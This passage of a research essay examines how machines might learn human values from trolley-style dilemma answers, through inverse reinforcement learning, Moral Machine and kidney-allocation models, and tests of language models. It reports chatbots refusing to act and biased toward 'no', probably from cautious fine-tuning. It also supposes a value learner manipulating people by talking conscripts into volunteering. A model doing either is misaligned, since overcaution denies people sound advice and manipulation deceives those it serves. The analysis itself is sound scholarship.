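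On an ideal-advisor theory, the man's reaction is a mistake if a better-informed and more rational version of himself would not want him to act on it. *Facts and Values* (Railton, 1986) defends an account of this kind, though as a theory of what is good for a person rather than of what is right. On this view, the man's judgment could be a mistake even if the disposition that produced it is not. The advisor might think that pushing is right in this one case and still want the man to keep his aversion to it, because someone without that aversion would be dangerous in ordinary life.

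These views differ further over the dust specks. If harms add up without limit, a realist will say that choosing the specks is wrong, however carefully someone has thought about it. For a constructivist, Dagher may be making no mistake, since he understands the ladder and rejects the principle it depends on. But someone who accepts every step and still chooses the specks has to revise some part of their view. The ideal advisor is little help here, because being fully informed about 3^^^3 people would require a mind so unlike ours that it is unclear why his preferences should count as an improved version of anyone's.

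Goetz suggested that a procedure for deciding which judgments are mistakes would require people to agree that only utilitarian ethics is valid and on how to add up utilities. That would settle the matter only by assuming from the start that refusing to push is an error. He was also too pessimistic in thinking that nothing can be done without a general procedure. If a woman approves of pulling the switch only when she hasn't just read about the footbridge, realists, constructivists and ideal-advisor theorists can all say that something has gone wrong. Hardly anyone thinks that the order in which she reads two stories affects whether she may kill someone, and she would probably agree that it doesn't. We can correct for such influences while the dispute about pushing continues.

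## What a learner can and cannot infer from dilemma answers

A machine that learns values from people's answers can't infer what people value without assuming something about the mistakes they make, which is Goetz's problem of telling values from errors.

Researchers usually treat learning a person's values from her choices as inverse planning, which means inferring which values would have made those choices likely. The result depends on the planner, the assumed and possibly biased process that turns her values into choices. Most of the technical work is in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that represents a person's values as a reward function, which assigns points to actions and their results.

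Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use Bayes' rule for the inference:

P(values | choices) ∝ P(choices | values) × P(values).

The last term is how plausible the values were before the learner saw any choices. The planner supplies the term before it. Most researchers assume a noisy planner, which follows the formula from the discussion of unstable answers. For a choice between acting and doing nothing, it becomes

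P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔU)),

where ΔU is the utility of acting minus the utility of doing nothing.

### Two explanations of the same answers

Suppose, as an illustration, that 80% of a group would pull the switch and 30% would push the man. A learner that treats the group as one noisy chooser can run the formula backwards:

ΔU = ln(P / (1 − P)).

This gives 1.39 for the switch and −0.85 for the push. Both acts save five people and kill one, for a net gain of four lives. A function that counts only lives must therefore give both acts the same ΔU, and its best prediction is 55% for each.

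Now let w be the value of a life and c a cost for pushing. The two percentages require

4w = 1.39 and 4w − c = −0.85,

so w is about 0.35 and c is about 2.23. Dividing c by w shows that pushing costs as much as 6.4 net lives. The fitted function also makes predictions about new cases. With ten people on the track, pushing saves nine lives on balance, and 71% should approve.

The learner has treated the penalty for pushing as part of the group's values. It could instead assume that the group values only lives and that a bias in their planner subtracts 2.23 from the appeal of any act that involves pushing.

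| | Cost in the values | Cost in the planner |
|---|---|---|
| What people value | 0.35 per net life, minus 2.23 for a push | 0.35 per net life |
| Predicted approval of the switch | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted approval of pushing to save five | 30% | 30% |
| Predicted approval of pushing to save ten | 71% | 71% |
| What a machine that acts on the values does on the footbridge | Refuses | Pushes |

The formula depends only on the total, so the two explanations make the same prediction for every number of people on the track. More answers would estimate the 6.4 more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The learner could also attribute part of the 6.4 to each. The machine refuses to push someone to save five if the values include a cost of more than four lives, and pushes if the cost is lower.

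The percentages are also averages, so 6.4 may not describe any individual, as with the function fitted to the war dilemma. Asking each person repeatedly would give a figure for that person, but would not show whether it reflects a value or a bias.

### Why behavior alone does not separate values from the planner

The example is a special case of a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits her behavior when combined with a suitable planner. The proof is that, for any reward function, the planner can be a process that ignores it and produces exactly what she does.

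When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle doesn't help a learner infer a person's values from her choices, because some absurd explanations of those choices are very simple. In one, she values nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she values each act she performs for its own sake and is perfectly rational. In a third, she hates everything she does and is perfectly irrational, always picking the option she likes least.

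They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for her complete behavior has 1,000 bits. An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function reproduces her behavior. That step might take 20 more bits, so no explanation can be shorter than 980 bits. But adding a few instructions to the program for her behavior is enough to produce each absurd explanation, for a total of perhaps 1,020 bits, so the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible.

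A sensible explanation probably needs more, since it must also record which of her choices were mistakes and how large each one was. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the digits of students' social security numbers changed what they would pay. An explanation of the students' behavior has to specify how strong this effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and support it with the long history of failed attempts to find a simple rule for separating people's values from their errors.

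Simplicity also fails in a way that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take any sensible explanation and reverse every value, and also reverse the planner so that it seeks what it used to avoid, the behavior stays the same and the program grows by only a few instructions. Simplicity therefore gives the learner almost no reason to think that a woman who pulls the switch wants the five to live rather than die.

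The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but she would have to know that explanation already.

The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 to a person and the worst is worth 0, and the machine achieves 7, a loss of 3. If the person's values are the reverse, the best outcome is worth 0 and the machine has achieved −7, a loss of 7. The two losses always add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more.

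We rule out explanations that nobody believes, such as that people hate everything they do, by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even a weak one, such as that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy, excludes the woman who hates all her own acts. It doesn't help with the cost of pushing, because both explanations in the table are sensible, and people who agree about nearly every other case still disagree about which is right.

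Some ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the planner. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavior determines a person's reward function only up to a term that depends on her situation. For example, the learner could add reward when she enters a room and subtract it when she leaves, and the reward function would still predict the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a researcher can't infer a person's rewards, her beliefs about what her acts will do, and how much she discounts the future all at once from her choices without adding further restrictions.

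### Assumptions that can help

One approach is to specify a bias in advance and look for its effects. Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that are close. They divided the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how strong the tendency is.

Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut shop on the way at 6. When she sets out, the shop is four steps away and the café six, so their discounted values are 6/5 = 1.2 and 10/7 = 1.43, and she heads for the café. When she reaches the shop, it is worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth only 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

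Evans and colleagues programmed a learner that allowed for false beliefs, random noise and both kinds of discounting. In one test, it was given a person's choices, two of the donut shop and one of the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, whereas a model without the bias inferred that she preferred donuts. Human judges reasoned similarly. When 120 people rated explanations for routes like Alice's and Beth's, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation highest.

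This learner can detect hyperbolic discounting because it leaves distinctive traces, such as changed plans and long detours. But those traces don't show that the discounting is a bias. The researchers assumed that Alice's preference at the start of her walk, rather than her preference at the shop door, reflects what she values. Most of us would agree, but someone who thinks people should live in the moment might not.

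A woman who regarded her reluctance to push as a weakness might arrange in advance for someone else to do the pushing, much as Beth takes the longer route. Her arrangement would still be ambiguous evidence, since she might sincerely think it worse to kill a man herself than to have him killed.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes another approach, which is to learn the planner from examples where people's rewards are known, then apply it to new behavior. In a game that pays people for points, for instance, researchers know the goal and can observe how players fall short of it. They don't have this knowledge for the footbridge case. A learner could use people's mistakes in games to interpret their refusal to push, but only by assuming that they make the same kinds of mistakes in the dilemma.

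Researchers can also intervene instead of just watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, imagine someone who chooses repeatedly among slot machines while an observer sees only which machine she plays. Suppose a machine pays out half the time, and she notices every win but mistakes 40% of the losses for wins. To her, the machine seems to pay out 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. She will behave just like a player who sees accurately and whose machine really pays out 70% of the time, however long the observer watches, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule.

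If a player's bias depends on what she already believes, an observer can detect it by making her favorite machine lose many times in a row. An unbiased player gives up on the machine, but a player with strong confirmation bias who is already confident in it interprets the losses as wins and keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of losses can separate the two as reliably as the observer wants. This intervention can fail when the bias is fixed, regardless of the player's beliefs. For example, a player who sometimes overlooks a win but never imagines one sees a run of losses exactly as an unbiased player does. Whether an observer can detect confirmation bias without intervening is still an open question.

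The penalty for pushing in the table could be either a real preference or a fixed bias. Both explanations predict the same choices even if an experimenter changes how many people are on the track or makes the push harmless, as long as we assume nothing more about when the bias operates. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that more data can't help in such a situation. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same observations but recommend different actions. A learner chooses each action with the same probability under both hypotheses, and the two probabilities add up to at most 100%, so under at least one hypothesis it is right at most half the time.

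That proof also assumes that the learner has no other evidence, such as a reliable statement of what the person wants. One could ask the woman whether a machine should respect her reluctance to push. Her reply would help more than her answers to another hundred trolley cases, although the learner would still have to assume something about how such replies relate to her values. People's views of their own rationality can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about which of two answers to a problem was rational, and some participants changed their minds.

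De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests asking why people value what they do. If Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu, the shot has no value to her apart from its effects. A utility function records only that she ranks getting the shot above not getting it, not why, so a learner can't use it to predict that she would skip the shot if she were already immune. De Font-Reaulx thinks that people's values are mostly connected by reasons like this, so a machine could work out what they think of outcomes they have never faced. He is confident, for example, that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom.

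A woman may object to pushing people only because it usually hurts them. Her utility function already counts the deaths in the footbridge case, so a separate penalty for pushing would count the same harm twice, and the learner should remove it. But if she objects to pushing in itself, the learner should keep the penalty as part of her values. De Font-Reaulx's structure can represent this difference, unlike a bare utility function, but the learner still needs evidence of her reasons.

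*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, that people's values can be inferred from their choices in economic games in fine detail and with well-calibrated uncertainty. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the inference includes the missing assumption, a model of how people choose. That assumption may be fairly safe in a game about dividing money.

### What happens when the assumed planner is wrong

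No model of human decision-making is exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small mistake does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved which mistakes a learner can tolerate under the standard planners. A learner that assumes people always choose the best option can tolerate none. A learner that assumes the noisy planner can still identify the best action as long as people choose it more often than any other, even if the exact percentages don't follow the formula. To recover a person's whole ranking of ways to behave, this learner can be wrong only about how noisy her choices are.

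In the switch and footbridge example, misjudging how noisy people's answers are is harmless. If people are twice as noisy as the learner assumes, it underestimates both w and c by half, but their ratio doesn't change, so the estimated penalty for pushing is still 6.4 lives. A bias that changes the majority's answer is much more serious. If people's values favor pushing but only 30% of them would push, the learner will conclude that refusing is best.

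Wrong assumptions about people's beliefs can also distort what a learner infers. The estimated penalty for pushing, 6.4 lives, assumes that everyone believed the push would work. Suppose they instead thought it had a 50% chance of stopping the trolley. The pushed man would die whether or not the trolley stopped, so pushing would save 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 lives on average. The penalty that fits the same answers would then fall to 3.9 lives. A push that was certain to work would save a net four lives, so a machine using the lower penalty would push in that case, even if it counted the penalty as a genuine value.

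Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how large the errors can become on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions give the same ranking of all ways of behaving. With any of the standard planners, even the slightest mistake about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce an error of 0.5, which means the learned values are almost unrelated to the real ones. Tiny differences in behavior can also correspond to opposite values. Someone who picks A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks A 49.9% of the time, but under the noisy planner they rank the two options in opposite ways.

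These are worst-case results, which show that some reward functions lead to large errors but not that people's real values do. The scale also leaves out how strongly a person cares, so it counts reversing a very weak preference as a very large error. Errors about discounting hardly matter in a trolley case, where everything happens at once. Skalse and Abate suggest that researchers could avoid some of the errors by restricting which reward functions they consider, but they would then have to be sure they hadn't excluded the true one.

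### Forced choices and graded ones

Most sacrificial dilemmas offer two options and fixed numbers. If someone refuses to push one man to save five, and answered without error, a learner can infer only that the person considers pushing worse than a net loss of four lives. The person might consider it as bad as losing five lives, 500, or more than any number. A machine would behave very differently in a disaster that threatened a city depending on which of these it learned.

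Varying the number of people on the track narrows the range. If a woman refuses to push one person to save five but agrees to do it to save ten, her aversion to pushing is equivalent to between four and nine net lives saved. Someone who refuses even to save a million may be following an absolute rule. Intermediate options, like those in the war dilemma, can show more, because a compromise reveals roughly how the person balances the two considerations. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and a choice among five provides at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

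Noise can serve a similar purpose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who gradually learns to choose well, and finds that in general her behavior reveals only which action she prefers in each situation. If her errors follow the noisy formula, a learner can also estimate how strongly she prefers it, because she makes more errors when the options are close in value. The figure of 6.4 lives depends on this assumption. If everybody had pulled the switch and nobody had pushed, the learner could have concluded only that the figure was above four.

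Forced choices can also record preferences that people don't have, as with the person who cannot compare torture with dust specks. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), such a person may first discard the clearly worse options, then pick among the rest by a secondary criterion, which may be partly random.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two kinds of indecision. You may feel strongly pulled both ways about whether a trolley should spare your mother or 1,000 strangers, but not care whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Forced choices can split 50–50 in both cases, though a machine should presumably treat the first with much more caution. In their simulations, learners needed considerably fewer questions when people could report that they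 were undecided, even if they didn't say which kind.

Other values do not show up in dilemma answers, whichever options someone picks. Suppose a man wants a rule for emergencies that does not always sacrifice the same neighborhood. In any single case with equal numbers on both sides, he has no reason to favor either neighborhood, so he picks at random. A learner would conclude that he is indifferent and that, to him, always sacrificing the poorer neighborhood is as good as taking turns. Flanigan and Si prove that one-at-a-time comparisons cannot reveal even that some priorities of this kind exist, because these priorities concern the rule as a whole.

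### Choosing which questions to ask

People won't answer thousands of dilemmas, so researchers often use active learning, in which a program picks each question based on the previous answers. To find how heavily a person weighs pushing, on a scale of 0 to 32 lives, the program could start in the middle and halve the range with each answer. Five error-free answers would locate the weight to within one life. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies such methods to heart transplants, proves that learning the weights of d considerations to within an error of ε requires a number of questions at least proportional to d × log(1/ε).

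Halving soon leads to close calls, where people's answers are noisiest. Under the function fitted earlier, 46% of people would push when doing so saved six lives on balance. A researcher asking only this question would need several hundred answers to distinguish that from an even split.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people comparing pairs of cases to test how much such problems matter. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, chosen either at random or by one of two active-learning methods. The researchers then checked how well the learned weights predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

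They first made the simulated people change their preferences partway through. When cases had five features and people began to rely on only the most important one after ten questions, the better active method overtook random questions within ten more. But when cases had ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method did better than random questions, and sometimes they did worse, because they had selected their earlier questions to learn preferences that people no longer had.

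Active questions also had less of an advantage over random ones when the learner had the wrong model of how people decide. Some simulated people followed if–then rules, such as favoring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age, but the learner assumed they added up weighted features. In that case, active questions did no better than random ones when there were few features, and only slightly better when there were many. The advantage also shrank when people considered facts the learner could not observe.

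The effect of noise depended on its source. When people weighed the features consistently but sometimes gave the wrong answer in close cases, the better active method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, it helped only if the variation was small. A woman who treats pushing as being as bad as three deaths in one dilemma and ten in the next is an example of this second kind of noise. These results come from simulated people, so they show which conditions would make active learning work poorly, but not how common those conditions are among real people. Keswani and colleagues recommend finding out how stable people's preferences are before relying on active learning.

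Every method also depends on the researcher's choice of which features to vary. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so nobody can select a useful few without some theory of what people value. If a researcher varied only the number of people on the track and used a switch in every case, no number of answers would reveal that pushing someone matters to people.

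## Models fitted to people's answers, and language models trained on human text

To study many features of a dilemma at once, Awad and colleagues built Moral Machine, the website that also collected the trolley answers from 42 countries. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups combined twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and some were crossing the road illegally. By the time the main results appeared in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), the site had about 40 million answers from more than 200 countries.

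### Weights for 1.3 million people

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18 million of these answers to build a system that could choose for the car. It modeled each of 1.3 million visitors as a noisy chooser whose utility function is a weighted sum of 23 features of an outcome. The system averages everyone's weights and picks the outcome that scores highest under that average.

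Visitors answered only about 14 questions each, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with just ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter led to the correct collective choice among five options 84% of the time, rising to 92% with 100 answers per voter.

On the Moral Machine data, the system agreed with a simulated vote 98.2% of the time when there were two options. But the voters in that test were themselves models, so the figure shows only that averaging the weights rarely changes the result of the vote, not how well the system predicts real people. Averaging could change the result if, for example, two voters preferred sparing the passengers by 1 point each and a third preferred sparing the pedestrians by 3. The average would then favor the pedestrians, although the majority would favor the passengers.

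Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise in visitors' answers to cancel out, although a bias that most visitors share would not. They also acknowledged that gender and profession perhaps shouldn't determine who lives, but they included both among their model's features. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects more broadly to this kind of work, on the grounds that we can't infer what a car ought to do from facts about people's preferences alone.

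*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that learns more from a few answers. The model weighs features that characters in the dilemmas share, such as being old, female or a doctor, and assumes that people in the same group have similar weights. It also learns which weights go together. If people who care a lot about infants usually care about pregnant women too, the model can use a person's answer about one to estimate how much that person cares about the other.

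The team trained the model on each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. It beat three simpler models, including one fitted to each person separately. But eight answers can't determine 18 weights, so the model fills the gaps with values typical of the group, and its estimates could easily miss an unusual rule that one person follows.

Kim and colleagues also found that American visitors took longer over dilemmas that were close calls under the model. We would expect this if people weigh considerations against each other, but a conflict between two rules might also slow them down.

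Researchers still fit weighted sums to these data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) estimates 24 weights for each of 137 countries and treats every country as a voter.

### What a weighted sum missed

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) investigated what such models leave out. Given enough data, a neural network can learn almost any pattern that helps predict people's choices, but its thousands of parameters don't explain the pattern. The researchers looked for dilemmas where the network and a weighted sum disagreed, identified what those dilemmas had in common, and added the missing feature to the sum.

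They compared the sum with the network's predictions instead of with the raw data because the largest gaps between a model and raw data are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans, and the network predicted 17% for the first dilemma.

The team tested each model on answers it had not seen, using 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians.

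| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A weight for each kind of character | 71.9% |
| Character weights and both penalties | 75.6% |
| The same, with the missing features added | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row shows roughly the best any model could do without knowing who is answering. A simple weighted sum comes close to that limit, and the network improves on it by only 1.2 percentage points. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same team, found that the network needed more than 100,000 answers to overtake the weighted sum. An ordinary laboratory experiment would probably not have shown that the weighted sum was missing anything.

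The weighted sum still made large errors on some dilemmas. In the examples below, from the earlier paper, the car is heading for someone crossing illegally and can save that person only by swerving into someone crossing legally.

| In the car's path | Alternative victim | People who swerved | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | Cat | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Man | Cat | 69% | 31% | 73% |
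| Boy | Old man | 65% | 35% | 66% |

In the first two cases, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a human and a cat. The team corrected this by adding a bonus for humans that applies only in choices between humans and animals. They added a similar term for choices between the young and the old.

The preference for humans works like another weight in that many visitors did not treat it as absolute, although Agrawal and colleagues describe it as a moral rule that doesn't depend on consequences. When the car was heading for a man and the alternative was a dog, 81% saved the man if he was crossing legally and 66% if he was crossing illegally. At least 15% of people therefore seem to have let the man's lawbreaking influence a choice that an absolute rule would have settled.

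This weight is unusual, though, because it depends on who is in the other group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every human or animal adds 1 point to a group, and that an all-human group gets 3 extra points against an all-animal group. Two humans then beat four dogs by 5 to 4, the four dogs beat a mixed group of one human and two dogs by 4 to 3, and the mixed group beats the two humans by 3 to 2. These preferences form a circle, as in the trap door example, and a utility function can't reproduce them unless the description of each outcome includes the alternative.

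A utility function could avoid the circle by giving the 3 points to any group that contains a human. The first human in a group would then count for much more than the second, which would also explain why people swerved to save the man from the car. Asking people about mixed groups could help show which account is right.

The difference would matter for a machine that had to learn how much people value dogs. In a model fitted without the bonus, a man's weight was 0.69 and a dog's was 0.15. In the final model, the weights were 0.34 and 0.33, because other terms accounted for most of the preference for humans. Anyone who read the final weights as values would conclude that people care about dogs almost as much as they do about men.

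Some of the weighted sum's other mistakes are easier to reconcile with a utility function. When the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally and the alternative was an old woman, 66% saved the girl. When a younger woman was added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's group. The weighted sum predicts no change, because the two younger women cancel out. People apparently blamed the group more when it included an adult who should have known better. A utility function can represent this by giving illegal crossing a larger penalty when the group includes an adult, whoever is on the other side.

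Another pattern looks more like bias. When there was no crossing signal and the car had to hit either a man or a woman, people tended to treat a man in its path as if he were crossing illegally, but gave a woman in its path more benefit of the doubt. They also treated large people more harshly than athletes in this way. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people looked for a reason to blame the person they already wanted to save less. If so, a learner that counted this pattern among people's values would be including an excuse for a preference they already had.

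The team confirmed most of these patterns in new experiments. Participants also chose to save criminals over dogs 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they chose to save other humans over dogs, so the bonus for being human did not fully apply to criminals.

### How people choose between kidney patients

Moral Machine collected too few answers from each visitor to show how individuals decide. Research on who should receive a donated kidney reveals more about this, because participants answer many more questions and some have explained their reasoning.

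Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public while they compared patients. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed the information, for example by considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some gave patients points for favorable features or ignored features to simplify the decision. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgments.

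One of the methods people described, called tallying, counts how many features favor each patient. Suppose a man wants to favor patients who would gain more years of life, have more dependents, or have waited longer, and has to choose among these three:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5 |

He prefers A to B because A does better on years of life and dependents, B to C because B does better on years of life and waiting time, and C to A because C does better on dependents and waiting time. Unlike the woman with the trap door, he is following a method that people say they use.

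Many people could not adequately justify their different judgments about the two loop cases, so the reasons people give in interviews for their kidney decisions may not be the ones that produced them. A model that predicts their choices provides a separate test of those reasons.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models around the rules people had described. Each model first transforms each feature, for example with a threshold, then adds up the results to choose a patient. The team tested the models on 55 participants from the experiment that repeated kidney questions over up to ten sessions. They also simulated five decision-makers who used rules from the interviews. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, to anyone with dependents, and to anyone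 who had waited more than six years.

| Model | First group (15 people) | Second group (40 people) | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The heuristic model predicted the simulated decision-makers better than the weighted sum did, as expected, since they were programmed to follow such rules. With real people, its advantage was at most one percentage point, much less than the variation between participants. The accuracy figures alone give little reason to think that people use the rules they described.

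They don't show that people use weighted sums either. For one participant, the heuristic model was right 78% of the time and the weighted sum 76%, but the two described the person differently. In the heuristic model, a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and extra years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. The weighted sum could not represent either pattern.

Models that are almost equally accurate can lead to different decisions in new cases. Suppose a woman gives a patient 1 point for having any dependents, and every patient she is asked about has either none or one. A weighted sum that adds 1 point per dependent predicts all her answers. But it gives a patient with five dependents a 4-point lead over a patient with one, even though she would score them equally. Cousins and colleagues tested their models on randomly selected answers from the same set of questions,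 which wouldn't expose this kind of mistake.

The heuristic model is also a utility function. The team assumed, among other things, that the chance of someone choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. They proved that each patient then has a score, and that the person's choice depends only on the difference between the two patients' scores. The experiment therefore compared utility functions that rise in a straight line with ones that can bend or jump. It did not test whether people have a utility function. Neither kind can represent the man whose tallying gives him circular preferences.

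### Language models that prefer to do nothing

Large language models learn to predict text that people have written, so their answers to dilemmas might seem an easy way to learn about human values. Some researchers have proposed using the models in place of human participants. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with people. They asked the models to advise on people's decisions or predict them.

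The first experiment in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to a preprint of the paper, the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When weighing costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and they favored inaction more strongly than people did.

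In a second experiment, most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", a bias people did not share. The models' advice could therefore depend on whether the question was about acting or refraining from acting. In the preprint, GPT-4o was the only model without this bias.

A bias against acting is different from a bias toward answering "no". Let a measure how strongly a model favors acting, and let b be its bias toward "no". If we ask whether to act, it answers yes only when a is greater than b. If we ask whether to refrain, it answers yes only when −a is greater than b. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, it answers no both times, so it advises against acting and then against not acting. A utility function could include a penalty for acting, which would explain the negative a, but it can't include b, because the wording of the question determines which choice b favors.

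The third experiment replaced the usual emergencies with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases, but the human participants did not.

Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from this stage. Companies may have rewarded cautious answers in general and, as a side effect, made the models reluctant to act. Whatever the reason, the results are better evidence of how companies train chatbots than of what people value. A value learner that treated a chatbot's answers as human ones would overestimate how much people object to acting.

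These biases may not persist, since companies change their training methods with each new model. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with people and described patterns that depend on context, rather than a general utilitarian bias. Researchers would need to repeat the experiments on each new model to know whether its advice still flips with the wording.

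### Utility functions fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether language models have consistent preferences of their own. The team had models such as GPT-4o and Llama choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They concluded that the models have coherent value systems that grow stronger with scale, "suggesting the emergence of genuine internal utilities". In one example, GPT-4o's fitted function assigned about the same utility to one Japanese life as to ten American lives.

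A good fit is no stronger evidence of an internal utility function here than in the war dilemma, where simple rules could also produce consistent choices. A larger model might be more consistent because it is better at matching descriptions to their usual answers, without computing a single measure of value. Testing whether the model has such a function would require evidence about what happens inside it as well as what it chooses.

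Forced choices can make a language model appear to have preferences it doesn't have, just as they can with people. If a slight association with a word in the question shifts the model's choices the same way each time, that shift shows up in the fitted function as a preference.

A weak response to numbers can then turn a modest tilt into an extreme exchange rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the utility of saving N people is k × ln N, plus a constant that depends on their nationality. A model picks one Japanese person over one American 76% of the time, which means a difference in utility of about 1.15 under the noisy-choice formula. The number of Americans whose lives would balance one Japanese life is then

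e^(1.15/k).

If k is 2, the answer is about 1.8 Americans. If k is 0.5, it is about 10, although the model's choice between two individuals hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the figure of 10 could mistake scope insensitivity for extreme prejudice.

Most of the chatbots that Cheung and colleagues tested gave different advice when the question reversed the meaning of "yes", so a function fitted to answers in one format might not predict answers in another. A stronger test would include "equally good" as a possible answer, fit the function to one set of wordings, and use it to predict choices under the rest.

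Even a preference that passed this test could have come from human text, fine-tuning, or both. Researchers could check whether the same model had the preference before fine-tuning and whether people who answer the same questions share it. If it appears only after fine-tuning, it is evidence about training. If people and the model before fine-tuning both have it, the model may well have learned it from what people wrote, though the people who write most online text are not a representative sample of humanity.

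## What each view recommends for value learning

If people's answers to the footbridge and dust-speck cases express a utility function, a machine should estimate that function and act on it. If the answers come from heuristics, an accurate model of them may reproduce people's mistakes, and researchers disagree about what the machine should learn instead.

### Estimating the trade-offs

If trolley-style dilemmas reveal a utility function, the machine has to learn the rates at which people trade one value against another. Researchers would therefore offer compromises, accept "undecided" as an answer and vary the number of people on the track. A machine using the penalty of 6.4 lives from the earlier example would refuse to push one man to save five but would push him to save ten. For the dust specks, researchers would raise the number of specks step by step. If no number changed a person's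 answer, they would fit a bounded function or a lexical ranking.

The rates also depend on context. In the war dilemma, civilians counted for less when they had supported the war and for more when the soldiers had volunteered, so a learner that used one average weight would be wrong about both kinds of war. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss learning a separate model for each value and letting the context set the weights. A machine could then benefit from changing the context. If it were trying to keep its losses down, for example, it would have a reason to talk conscripts into volunteering, because their deaths would then count for less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the method may still be adequate for systems with limited tasks and powers.

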